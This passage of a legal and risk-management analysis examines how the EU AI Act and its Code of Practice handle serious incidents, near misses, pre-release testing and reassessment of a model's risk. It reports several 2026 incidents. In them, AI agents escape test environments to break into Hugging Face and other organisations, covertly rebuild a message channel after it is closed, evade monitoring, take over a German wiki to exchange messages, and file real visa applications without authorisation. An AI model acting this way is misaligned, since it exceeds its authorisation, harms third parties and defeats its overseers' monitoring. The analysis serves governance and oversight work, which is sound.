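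The definition also does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but Measure 9.3 of the Code sets a reporting deadline for any "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights. Exfiltration means that an intruder, or the model itself, copies the numbers that make up the trained model out of secure storage. However, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so the drafters could not simply add a fifth kind of harm.

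On a narrow reading, a breach is a serious incident only if it also causes one of the four harms, for instance if attackers destroy valuable data or expose personal information. The separate deadline for breaches would still have a purpose, since it is shorter than the one for harm to property or fundamental rights. On a broader reading, a serious breach is enough. The example of exfiltration supports this reading, because stolen weights may not hurt anyone for months. The broader reading serves the Code's purpose better, but a provider that disputed it could cite the Act's wording.

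The definition also depends on whether harm occurred, rather than on how dangerous the model is. It includes an incident that causes a single death, even though a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale. It excludes a model's escape from its provider's control if no harm results, even though loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. If only serious incidents could reopen the decision, a provider could see its model repeatedly evade control without having to reconsider whether the risk was acceptable.

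### Why near misses count

Serious incident reports to the authorities cover harm that has already occurred, but a reassessment tests a prediction about future harm. An event can be strong evidence against that prediction even if, by luck, it caused no damage. Regulators of other dangerous technologies face the same issue. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists near-miss reporting as one of the design choices for a US system.

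Near misses are also useful because they are more common, so a company could discover that its estimate is wrong before anyone is harmed. The company in the earlier example expects 0.1 events of serious cyber misuse a year, so it would wait ten years on average for the first one. If one in twenty dangerous situations ends in serious misuse, it should also expect about two near misses a year. If it saw eight in the first year, its estimate would look badly wrong, because the chance of seeing that many would be about one in a thousand if the estimate were right and near misses occurred independently.

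The Code's definition of a near miss does not specify how close a serious incident must have come to happening. The definition is more workable if it requires a specific course of events that would have ended in one of the four harms had one or two circumstances been different. A broader reading would cover almost every occasion on which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, since serious harm could always have followed.

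*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that probably falls outside this narrower reading. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. It is hard to see how this could have led to a death or serious damage.

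Such an episode may still matter for the decision, because the fifth example in Measure 7.6 covers developments that suggest, for whatever reason, that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. If a provider had accepted a model's risks partly because the model reliably stayed within its instructions, twenty unauthorised submissions would be relevant evidence, whether or not anyone called them a near miss.

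### How a provider learns from another company's incident

Under the Code, whether another model counts as similar depends on what the provider assumes from the public or private information available to it. The provider does not need access to a competitor's weights or internal test results. The other model does not have to be one with systemic risk.

The Code of Practice requires the provider to look for information in sources such as media and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. When the provider identifies risks, it must take into account what it hears from the AI Office or from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The Code's recitals encourage companies to agree to share relevant information with each other.

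These sources differ greatly in how much they reveal. The short AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked another platform. That is enough to alert a competitor but not to show whether its own models might do the same. OpenAI staff gave a much fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. They explained how the behaviour had developed, why monitoring had missed it and how it returned after an attempted fix, according to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy. Another provider could check each of those points against its own systems.

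Even without such details or a competitor's cooperation, a provider can sometimes learn a lot by searching its own logs for the same kind of behaviour. Days after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its records, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reports, and disclosed similar incidents of its own. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

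The company in the running example could respond to another firm's incident in the same way. If it reads that a competitor's filter failed against a certain type of harmless-looking request, it can try such requests on its own filter. If the filter stops them, the company has a good reason to leave its assessment unchanged. If it doesn't, the company has direct evidence about its own model, and the exact details of the competitor's incident matter much less.

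Many incidents may never become known outside the company. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. Reports to the AI Office do not automatically help other providers, because the Office must keep them confidential. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the German wiki case described below.

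A provider can hardly have reasonable grounds to act on an incident it could not have discovered, but it would have a much weaker excuse for ignoring one that was in the news for weeks.

### Three incidents from 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to the test.

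Küsters reports that copies of the model had been passing useful results to each other through OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI closed the channel, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour apparently missed it, and the first sign was an unrelated outage about two months later.

This was clearly a cybersecurity breach, and it is easy to call it serious because Hugging Face is so widely used. It was therefore a serious incident on the broader reading of the Code. On the narrow reading, it was one only if the intrusion seriously harmed property or infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but a provider may report an event as a precaution, so the notification does not show that this was a serious incident. According to GovAI, California officials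 said that the incident did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The classification matters less for reassessment. Agents that broke into such a platform could quite plausibly have destroyed or corrupted material belonging to others, so the breach was at least a near miss.

#### OpenAI and the German wiki

OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company later filed an incident report with the Commission, which declined to say when it had received the report.

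OpenAI regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident does not clearly fall under the Code's deadlines for breaches or for serious harm. OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026).

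TNW found no theft and no demonstrated harm, so the takeover was probably not a serious incident. It would be a near miss if the messages had helped the agents towards something that could have caused one of the four harms. Otherwise, it was neither a serious incident nor a near miss, despite the report to the Commission.

It could still give a provider reason to reassess a model. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI systems as a tendency that can give rise to systemic risk, and the ability to evade human oversight as a dangerous capability. If the provider had stated in its Model Report that agents did not coordinate without permission, or that it would notice if they did, two months of unnoticed messages would contradict that statement.

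#### Anthropic and three organisations

The third case resembles the breach of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic's disclosure concerned cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in practice targets.

Unauthorised access is a breach, but not necessarily a serious one. A model that logs into a system and immediately leaves does less damage than one that copies customer records. Too little is known about the consequences of the three intrusions to call them all serious incidents. They were near misses if the access would have allowed the model to cause serious harm. That depends on what the model could reach, but it seems likely for at least some kinds of access.

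The cause of such incidents also affects what a provider should reconsider. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented, not to models outsmarting the people in charge of them. If that is correct, the incidents reveal more about the companies' security than about new abilities in their models. But a poorly sealed environment does not fully explain why a model carried on after reaching a real organisation. A provider would have to find out whether the model could have recognised that the target was real.

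### Does the Act apply to testing before release?

The dispute about incidents in testing begins with Article 2(8) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. According to recital 25 (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), lawmakers wanted to support innovation and scientific freedom, and they extended the exemption to product-oriented research. A company therefore does not lose the exemption merely because it intends to sell the model later.

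#### The case for the exemption

Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face breach, which he calls the most consequential AI security incident to date, likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The breach involved an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, and he reads Article 55's reporting duty as covering only providers of models on the market. He considers this a structural gap because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights, and wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents that occur before release.

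Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin, who recounts that report, says lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that opinions still differ on how the AI Office can use its powers before a company has finished testing a model.

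The European Commission has given this side some support. On a page about the Act's scope, it states without qualification that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

#### The case for duties along the whole lifecycle

When Soares asked about the recent incidents, however, the Commission replied that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of the main pre-training run until the model is retired. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. In Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories likewise promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and recital (a) explicitly includes development before release.

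The Act itself also imposes duties before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the training threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this during training. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. These rules suggest that the Act applies to models before their launch.

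Supporters of the exemption can answer that even if a provider has to prepare for release, not every test it runs is subject to the Act. They can also argue that the Code is a way to show compliance with Article 55 and cannot extend the Act's scope. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin nevertheless suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether companies are doing what they agreed to in the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, so either would find it awkward to argue that its promises about the entire lifecycle apply only from launch.

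#### Facts that could decide a particular case

The legal position may depend on whether the model in the test was unreleased. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), as described in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run remains part of the same model, before and after release. An experimental version that no customer has ever used might therefore legally belong to a model already on the market, and the company would then find it difficult to invoke the exemption for activity before release. This reasoning would not apply to a model from an entirely new pre-training run.

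It therefore matters which models took part in the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena describe only the more powerful of the two as unreleased, whereas MLex (2026) refers to more than one unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for Sol's part in the incident than for the other model's.

A model's use inside the company could matter too. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that Article 2(8) covers only activity before any deployment, internal or external. On this view, a company that lets its staff use an AI system for everyday work may already have put it into service. But the Act's definition of putting into service refers to a provider's own use "in the Union", so a company that used the system only in California could object that the definition does not cover it. Pistillo also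 considers other ways the Act could apply to internal systems.

The remaining uncertainty, which MLex notes, is how the exception for real-world testing applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems. "Testing in real world conditions" most naturally describes something a company plans, and none of these companies planned to attack outsiders. But the reasons for exempting laboratory work are much weaker once people outside the laboratory are affected. A company that contained its test carelessly should not be better off than one that openly arranged a real-world trial.

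*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable may depend on the details of the case. A similar breach might be reportable if a released model took part but fall outside the Act if none of the models involved had been released.

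The Commission appears to favour broad coverage in practice. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI's failure to report an incident in May, in which models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service for programmers. She says the Act required OpenAI to report it. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Neither step is a ruling on Article 2(8).

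On balance, the case for the exemption is strongest for a wholly new model that remains in a contained test, and weakest for a new version of a model that customers already use. A wholly new model that escapes containment falls between the two, and either Commission guidance or a court decision is needed to settle whether the exemption applies.

### Can an unreleased model's incident affect a released one?

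A provider does not need to resolve this dispute before reconsidering a model that is already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts certain activities from the Act, but it does not require the provider to ignore what it learns from them. The released model has a Model Report, and Measure 7.6 does not limit where the grounds for updating that report can come from.

The unreleased model may not yet have a full assessment to repeat. The provider must complete one before launch and should take the incident into account then. It is more urgent to check whether the incident is also relevant to a model the public is already using.

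A test version and the released version are sometimes legally the same model. Under the Code's glossary, "model" covers all versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. If a test version of a released model breaks into another company's system, the incident therefore involves the released model for the purposes of Measure 7.6. The provider can still argue that the public version's safeguards would have prevented the incident. That argument affects whether its justification for accepting the risk still holds, but the incident remains relevant.

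If the unreleased and released models are separate, the unreleased one may count as a similar model, although a much more powerful successor might have capabilities too different to qualify, even if it behaves in the same way. An incident involving the unreleased model can still be relevant under the fifth example or the general test if the two models share something that affects the released model's safety.

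Two models trained on similar data or with similar rewards may develop the same tendencies. According to Küsters, the OpenAI model that rebuilt the message channel had been trained on data that included the earlier messages between agents. If a company had used the same data to train a model already on the market, it would have good reason to check that model for similar behaviour. Shared training is weaker evidence of similar capabilities, because a successor may be able to carry out an attack that the older model could not.

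*Safeguards.* Shared safeguards can link an incident involving one model more directly to the decision about another. Suppose the company in the running example tests a successor behind the same filter that protects its released model. It had assumed that the filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, but the test shows that it stops only 80%, so twice as many get through as assumed. If serious misuse rises in proportion, the estimate for the released model doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 events a year, which is above the company's limit of 0.15. The company would first have to check that the filter performs equally badly with the released model. If it does, the incident has undermined the justification for accepting the released model's risk, even though that model was not involved.

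*The test environment.* A faulty environment can undermine the results of every model that the company tested in it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were looking for the solutions to their test. If an earlier model had found such solutions unnoticed, its score might have overstated its capabilities. Correcting that score would not make its risks less acceptable. But the company might also have concluded from the same tests that the model respected its limits, and it could no longer rely on that conclusion without checking the records. A weakness that affected only the successor's test would not cast doubt on the conclusions about the earlier model.

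## What evidence defeats the earlier finding?

An incident defeats the provider's finding of acceptable risk when it removes the support for a claim the finding depends on. The amount of damage is a poor guide, because the provider may have already allowed for damaging attacks of that kind and frequency, while a harmless event may show that a central test result was wrong. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to compare what it learns from the incident with the reasons it gave in its Model Report.

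Engineers in aviation and nuclear power justify a system's safety in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The Code does not require providers to write a safety case, but the justification in a Model Report serves the same purpose. In the literature on safety cases, a defeater is evidence or a reason that removes or weakens the support for a claim.

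### How defeaters work

The idea of defeat comes from philosophy. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has good reason to conclude that all swans are white. This conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new information can make it unreasonable even if every earlier observation was correct. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the sighting of a black swan in Australia. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right, but his word is no longer a reason to think so.

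A conclusion can also lose support because one of the facts behind it was wrong. Prakken calls an attack on a premise "undermining" in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply all three kinds of attack to safety arguments in *Eliminative Induction*, using the keypad of a medical device as an example. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the key markings are unambiguous because its logs show no user errors. Evidence that the markings caused user errors would rebut the claim. Evidence that the logs were inaccurate would undermine the premise. If the logs were accurate but covered too few trials, or unusual users or conditions, that would undercut the inference, because the absence of errors would show little.

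The company in the running example concluded from its hacking tests that its model was below the top tier for cyber offence. If the model then carries out an attack that only a top-tier model could manage, the incident rebuts that conclusion. If investigators find that a software fault recorded successful attempts as failures, the fault undermines the conclusion. If the scores were accurate but testers gave the model an hour for tasks that real attackers let it work on for a week, the incident undercuts the conclusion.

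The software fault and the short time limit leave the company without a good reason to believe that the model is below the top tier, though they do not show that it belongs there. Under the Code, that can be enough to defeat the earlier finding, because the test in Measure 7.6 concerns the justification for the finding, not whether the risks have become unacceptable.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats doubts in a similar way. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety cases, in which developers and reviewers can attach a doubt to any part of the argument. Until someone resolves the doubt, that part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, including the top claim that the system is safe. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the original argument stands. If it confirms the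 doubt, the developers must change the argument and possibly the system, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept as a residual risk.

Evidence that defeats a finding can itself be defeated. An intrusion may appear to involve the company's model until logs show that the attackers used a different one. The evidence may also remain evenly balanced. Pollock imagines a listener in a windowless room who hears from one person that it is raining and from another, equally reliable person that it is not. The listener should believe neither. Similarly, if a company's tests place a model below the top tier and an equally trustworthy analysis of an incident places it in that tier, the company should treat the tier as unknown rather than prefer the test result because it came first.

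The effect of a defeater also depends on how the argument is structured. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that many defeaters would be fatal to an argument resting only on a model's inability to cause harm, but matter less if the case also relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. The company in the example also has two grounds, that the model is of limited use to attackers and that the filter works. But its estimate of 0.1 serious events a year assumes both, so the estimate fails if either one is wrong.

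Arguments whose parts must all be true are sensitive to small doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse with seven such parts. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. If an incident reduced confidence in one part to 90%, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 86%, assuming the parts are independent.

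### Matching findings to the Model Report

The individual claims are easier to find because the Model Report must contain specifics as well as a general justification. Under Measure 7.3, which Zacherl reproduces, the provider must describe its evaluation and risk modelling results, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the limitations of its safety mitigations. Once the provider knows what caused an incident, it can check each entry against that cause.

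#### A capability that the tests missed

An incident that reveals an ability the tests missed rebuts the claim about the model's capabilities. It also undercuts the inference from low scores to low ability, which may affect other results from the same method. If testers missed the model's hacking skills because they gave it too few attempts, and they gave it equally few in the biology tests, the biology results need checking too.

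The evidence about safeguards can still be valid. A filter that stopped 90% of dangerous requests still stops 90%. But each request that gets through is now more useful to an attacker, so the provider can no longer rely on its earlier estimate of harm.

Such surprises are fairly likely because, as Lee and colleagues note, developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Surprises weaken the earlier finding less if the provider assumed from the outset that the model was capable. For example, Martino Lena reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities. If the model later completed a task it had refused in testing, this would not contradict OpenAI's assessment of its capabilities.

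#### A safeguard that failed

A single failure may be consistent with what the provider claimed. For example, a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests lets one in ten through. The incident casts doubt on the claim if it reveals a weakness that attackers can exploit repeatedly or teach to others.

How much else in the earlier finding is defeated depends on how heavily the decision relied on the safeguard. The Model Report should help determine this, because Measure 7.3 requires the provider to compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when its capabilities are fully elicited. In the running example, the estimate is 0.1 serious events a year when the filter stops 90% of dangerous requests. If misuse rises in proportion to the requests that get through, the estimate reaches the company's limit of 0.15 when the filter stops only 85%. At 88%, the estimate is 0.12, which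 uses up two fifths of the company's safety margin. The capability test results would still hold in either case.

Some safeguards matter more to the decision than others. Martino Lena reports that OpenAI found it harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reliably but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard. Signs of misalignment would weaken such a justification more than they would weaken one that treats alignment as one of several safeguards.

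#### A risk scenario that nobody had modelled

The provider's estimates for the scenarios it modelled may still be correct, but it can no longer conclude that "the risk is acceptable" from "the risk is acceptable in every scenario we considered". Goodenough and colleagues find the same weakness in their keypad example, where fixing every known design error makes the device safe only if the manufacturer has found all the relevant errors.

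Suppose the company considered criminals who use its model to write malicious software but not criminals who use it to search stolen emails for people to blackmail. The blackmail scenario adds to the existing estimate. If it adds more than the safety margin of 0.05 events a year, the total exceeds the limit.

#### A use that the provider did not foresee

An unforeseen use undermines an assumption about who uses the model, for what, or with which other systems. If the provider assumed that nobody would use the model to control physical equipment, and a water company connects it to its pumps, the provider's estimate of accidents did not cover that use. The results of its hacking tests may be unaffected.

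Providers are likely to meet this problem often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. GovAI adds that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard public access and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which could materially change a model's risk profile.

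An incident can also involve a use that the provider foresaw and prohibited. In that case, the premise about possible uses still holds, but the provider should ask whether it relied too much on users obeying the prohibition.

#### A test result that does not carry over to real conditions

Under the Code, a test result has external validity if evaluators can use it as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. An incident undercuts that validity if the model behaved differently in real use because it had better tools, more time or more information than in the test, or because it had detected that it was being tested.

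The original score is still an accurate record of the test, and the conclusion drawn from it may be true. But the provider needs other evidence for that conclusion, and for every other conclusion drawn from tests with the same shortcoming. Discovering the shortcoming can therefore affect more of the Model Report than discovering a single missed ability.

Outside reviewers raised this problem without an incident to prompt them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes three "counter-cases" they built against a safety case by Google DeepMind. In one, they argued that the evaluations could not adequately establish that the model lacked certain dangerous abilities. The tests showed how the model behaved in particular tasks, and it was unclear how the tested system compared with the one people would use, which might have additional tools.

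#### A listed condition that has come true

If a listed condition comes true, the provider has already conceded that its justification no longer holds, even if little or no harm occurred.

This does not show that the risk is unacceptable, and individual test results and the findings on unrelated risks still stand. After a full assessment, the provider may decide that it drew the condition too broadly and write a better one in the updated Model Report. But it cannot skip the assessment by arguing that the old condition was a mistake.

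### Why an expected incident may defeat nothing

A claim that a risk is acceptable often means that serious events will be rare, not that none will occur, so a single event may not refute it. The company in the example expected 0.1 serious events a year, so it accepted a 63% chance of at least one within ten years. If an attack occurs and investigators find that the attackers used a known method, and that the model and the filter performed as described, the event is consistent with the company's prediction.

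A harmful event should not automatically defeat the finding, because accepting a risk above zero means accepting that some harm may follow. Otherwise, a provider could rely on the finding only until the first such event, however rare these events were. That would fit poorly with the Code, which allows providers to express risks as probabilities and to plan for mitigations that fail.

If a provider claims that its model *cannot* carry out an attack without human help, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, because it allows no exceptions. Barrett and colleagues write that developers can make either a very strong claim, in which it is hard to have much confidence, or a weaker, probabilistic claim, in which they can have more. An incident can also refute the stronger claim more easily.

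An expected number of events also does not measure their severity. An allowance for attacks on single companies would not cover an attack that shuts down hospitals in several countries.

#### How much is "materially"?

The Code gives no number for "materially" in Measure 7.6, and its glossary does not define the word. A single percentage could hardly work for all providers, since some express risk as a rating and others as a probability.

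A workable test is whether the provider could have reached the same finding, for the same reasons and with an adequate safety margin, if it had known before release what it knows now. If the provider learned that its filter stops 89% of dangerous requests instead of 90%, its estimate would be 0.11 and the finding would very probably pass this test. If the filter stopped only 86%, the estimate of 0.14 would still be below the limit, but four fifths of the margin would be gone. This change looks material because the margin is part of the justification. Other readings are possible, and a provider could argue that a margin exists to be used up. That argument is weaker if the remaining margin no longer covers the uncertainties for which the provider needed it.

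### One event in the first six months

Suppose one serious cyber misuse event occurs within six months of the company releasing its model. The company had modelled the route used, and none of the listed conditions has been met. Does the event show that the estimate of 0.1 events a year was too low?

In the simplest model, events occur independently and at a constant average rate. At 0.1 events a year, the company should expect 0.05 in half a year. The chance of no event is then e^−0.05, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one is 4.9%. An event this early is surprising but not extraordinary. If twenty companies had each correctly estimated this rate, about one would on average have an event in its first six months.

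The 4.9% figure is not the probability that the estimate was right. Judging the estimate also requires knowing how much evidence supported it before the event. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about an unknown rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, shape and rate. In this example, the shape acts like a count of past events, and the rate parameter like the number of years in which they occurred. The estimate is the distribution's mean, which equals the shape divided by the rate parameter.

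An estimate based on weak evidence might have a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 10, as if the company had seen one event in ten years. With strong evidence, the parameters might be 10 and 100, which also give an estimate of 0.1 events a year. To update either estimate, the company adds 1 to the shape for the new event and 0.5 to the rate parameter for the half year. The new estimate is 2 ÷ 10.5 = 0.19 in the first case and 11 ÷ 100.5 = 0.11 in the second.

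| | Thin evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable experience before release | 1 event in 10 years | 10 events in 100 years |
| Estimate before the event | 0.10 a year | 0.10 a year |
| Chance that the true rate was above 0.15, judged before the event | 22% | 7% |
| Estimate after the event | 0.19 a year | 0.11 a year |
| Chance that the true rate is above 0.15, judged after the event | 53% | 11% |

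With thin evidence, the estimate rises above the limit of 0.15 and the justification fails. The company would need almost three more years without an event to bring the estimate back to the limit. With strong evidence, the event uses up only about a fifth of the margin, and the company has a good argument that its justification still holds.

The table also shows a weakness in the original decision. The margin was 0.05 in both cases, but in the case with little evidence there was already a 22% chance at release that the true rate was above the limit. The company could have calculated in advance that a single early event would overturn its finding, and included such an event among the conditions in its Model Report.

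### Where the calculation can mislead

#### Rare events

When events are rare, a year without one provides little reassurance. If the true rate is 0.1 events per year, the chance of a first year with no events is 90%. If the rate is twice as high, the chance is still 82%. A biological catastrophe should be far rarer, so a provider cannot wait for events and has to rely on tests, near misses and evidence about its safeguards.

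#### Undetected incidents

Victims may keep an attack secret or never learn that the attackers used a model. Barrett and colleagues estimated a 69% chance that undisclosed attacks would be a valid objection to the cyber argument they studied. That figure is weak evidence because they got it by repeatedly asking an older language model, GPT-4o-mini, but undisclosed attacks are still a real concern. If the company's record contained only half of all events, the 11 known events in 100.5 years would mean 22 actual ones, and the estimate would be 0.22, well above the limit. More years of observation would not correct this error.

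*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that assessors who do not know which failures occurred calculate their confidence for each possibility and adopt the lowest result. If the company suspects but cannot prove that its model played a part in a second attack, it could follow this advice by repeating the calculation with two events. The estimate would be 0.29 with thin evidence and 0.12 with strong evidence.

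#### A wrong model of the risk

Real attacks are not always independent. Once someone publishes a way around the filter, one attack may lead to dozens. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected reliability assessments. The rate can also rise as attackers learn to use a model better.

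The calculation with strong evidence gives an absurd answer if the company applies it mechanically. After five serious events in six months, the estimate would be 15 ÷ 100.5, or just under 0.15, so the company would still be within its limit. Yet if its assumptions were correct, the chance of five events in that time would be less than one in a hundred million, so the company should conclude that the assumptions were wrong.

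A company should also have to explain where its strong evidence came from. No general-purpose model has been on the market for 100 years, so a 100-year figure would have to combine the records of many models, most of them older and probably less capable. If the new model is much more useful to attackers, those records are evidence about a different risk.

The company should investigate the cause of the incident before it calculates anything. If attackers used a method that the company had considered impossible, an updated estimate of 0.11 is irrelevant, because the company calculated it from mistaken assumptions about the risk.

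### Can a provider judge its own defeaters?

The same event leads to an estimate of 0.19 or 0.11, depending on how strong the company judges its earlier evidence to be. If it makes that judgement after the event, it can in effect choose the estimate. The company also decides whether an attack counts as serious, whether the model contributed to it and whether the attackers' method was new.

Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, because developers set out to show that their own system is safe and tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Developers can do this without being dishonest. Martino Lena's complaint about the discretion the Code leaves to providers applies here too.

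#### Fixing indicators before release

A developer can decide before release what evidence would change the finding. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes two kinds of indicator, each with a threshold that the developer sets in advance. Key risk indicators track the level of danger, using measures such as the model's capabilities or the growing use of language models in cybercrime. Key control indicators track whether mitigations work well enough, using measures such as the model's score on a test of how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

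The company in the example could commit itself to a reassessment if:

- its filter stops fewer than 87% of dangerous requests in a monthly test;
- the updated estimate of serious misuse exceeds 0.13 events a year, using the starting parameters it recorded before release;
- an attacker succeeds by a route that none of its scenarios covers;
- it cannot establish within 30 days how its model contributed to a serious event.

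The first two thresholds are inside the limit of 0.15, so the company would act before using up its margin. The last prevents it from treating missing information as good news. The company could include these indicators among the conditions in its Model Report.

For biological risk, GovAI recommends that providers link capability thresholds to named responses and set up procedures for escalating findings after deployment. Lee and colleagues propose connecting the claims in a safety case to live measurements, so that developers can update the case as the system changes. At least some existing commitments are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider as saying it may update its safety cases and mitigations "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

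The provider chooses both the conditions and the thresholds, so it may list too few conditions or set the thresholds too loosely. But loose thresholds are easier to challenge than an explanation improvised after an incident, because the AI Office can compare them with other providers' thresholds from the day of release.

Indicators also cover only what someone thought of beforehand. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) criticises continuous safety monitoring systems for depending on triggers specified in advance and not supporting changes in context. A provider can measure how often its filter fails, but it cannot set a threshold for misuse that nobody has imagined. Crossing a threshold should therefore lead to a reassessment, but the general test in Measure 7.6 applies even if no threshold is crossed.

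#### Bringing in people who want to find flaws

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving the job of finding defeaters to people who did not build the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where the court does not expect the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. Their evidence that this works is mostly anecdotal. In one case, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not being strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

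A provider could use the same approach after an incident by asking one team to argue that the justification has failed and another to defend it. If neither team can show how strong the original evidence was, the provider could take the cautious method that Salako and Muhammad study, in which the assessor considers every starting belief consistent with the evidence and adopts the least favourable result. If the provider's evidence before release could plausibly have been thin, it would have to use 0.19 rather than 0.11.

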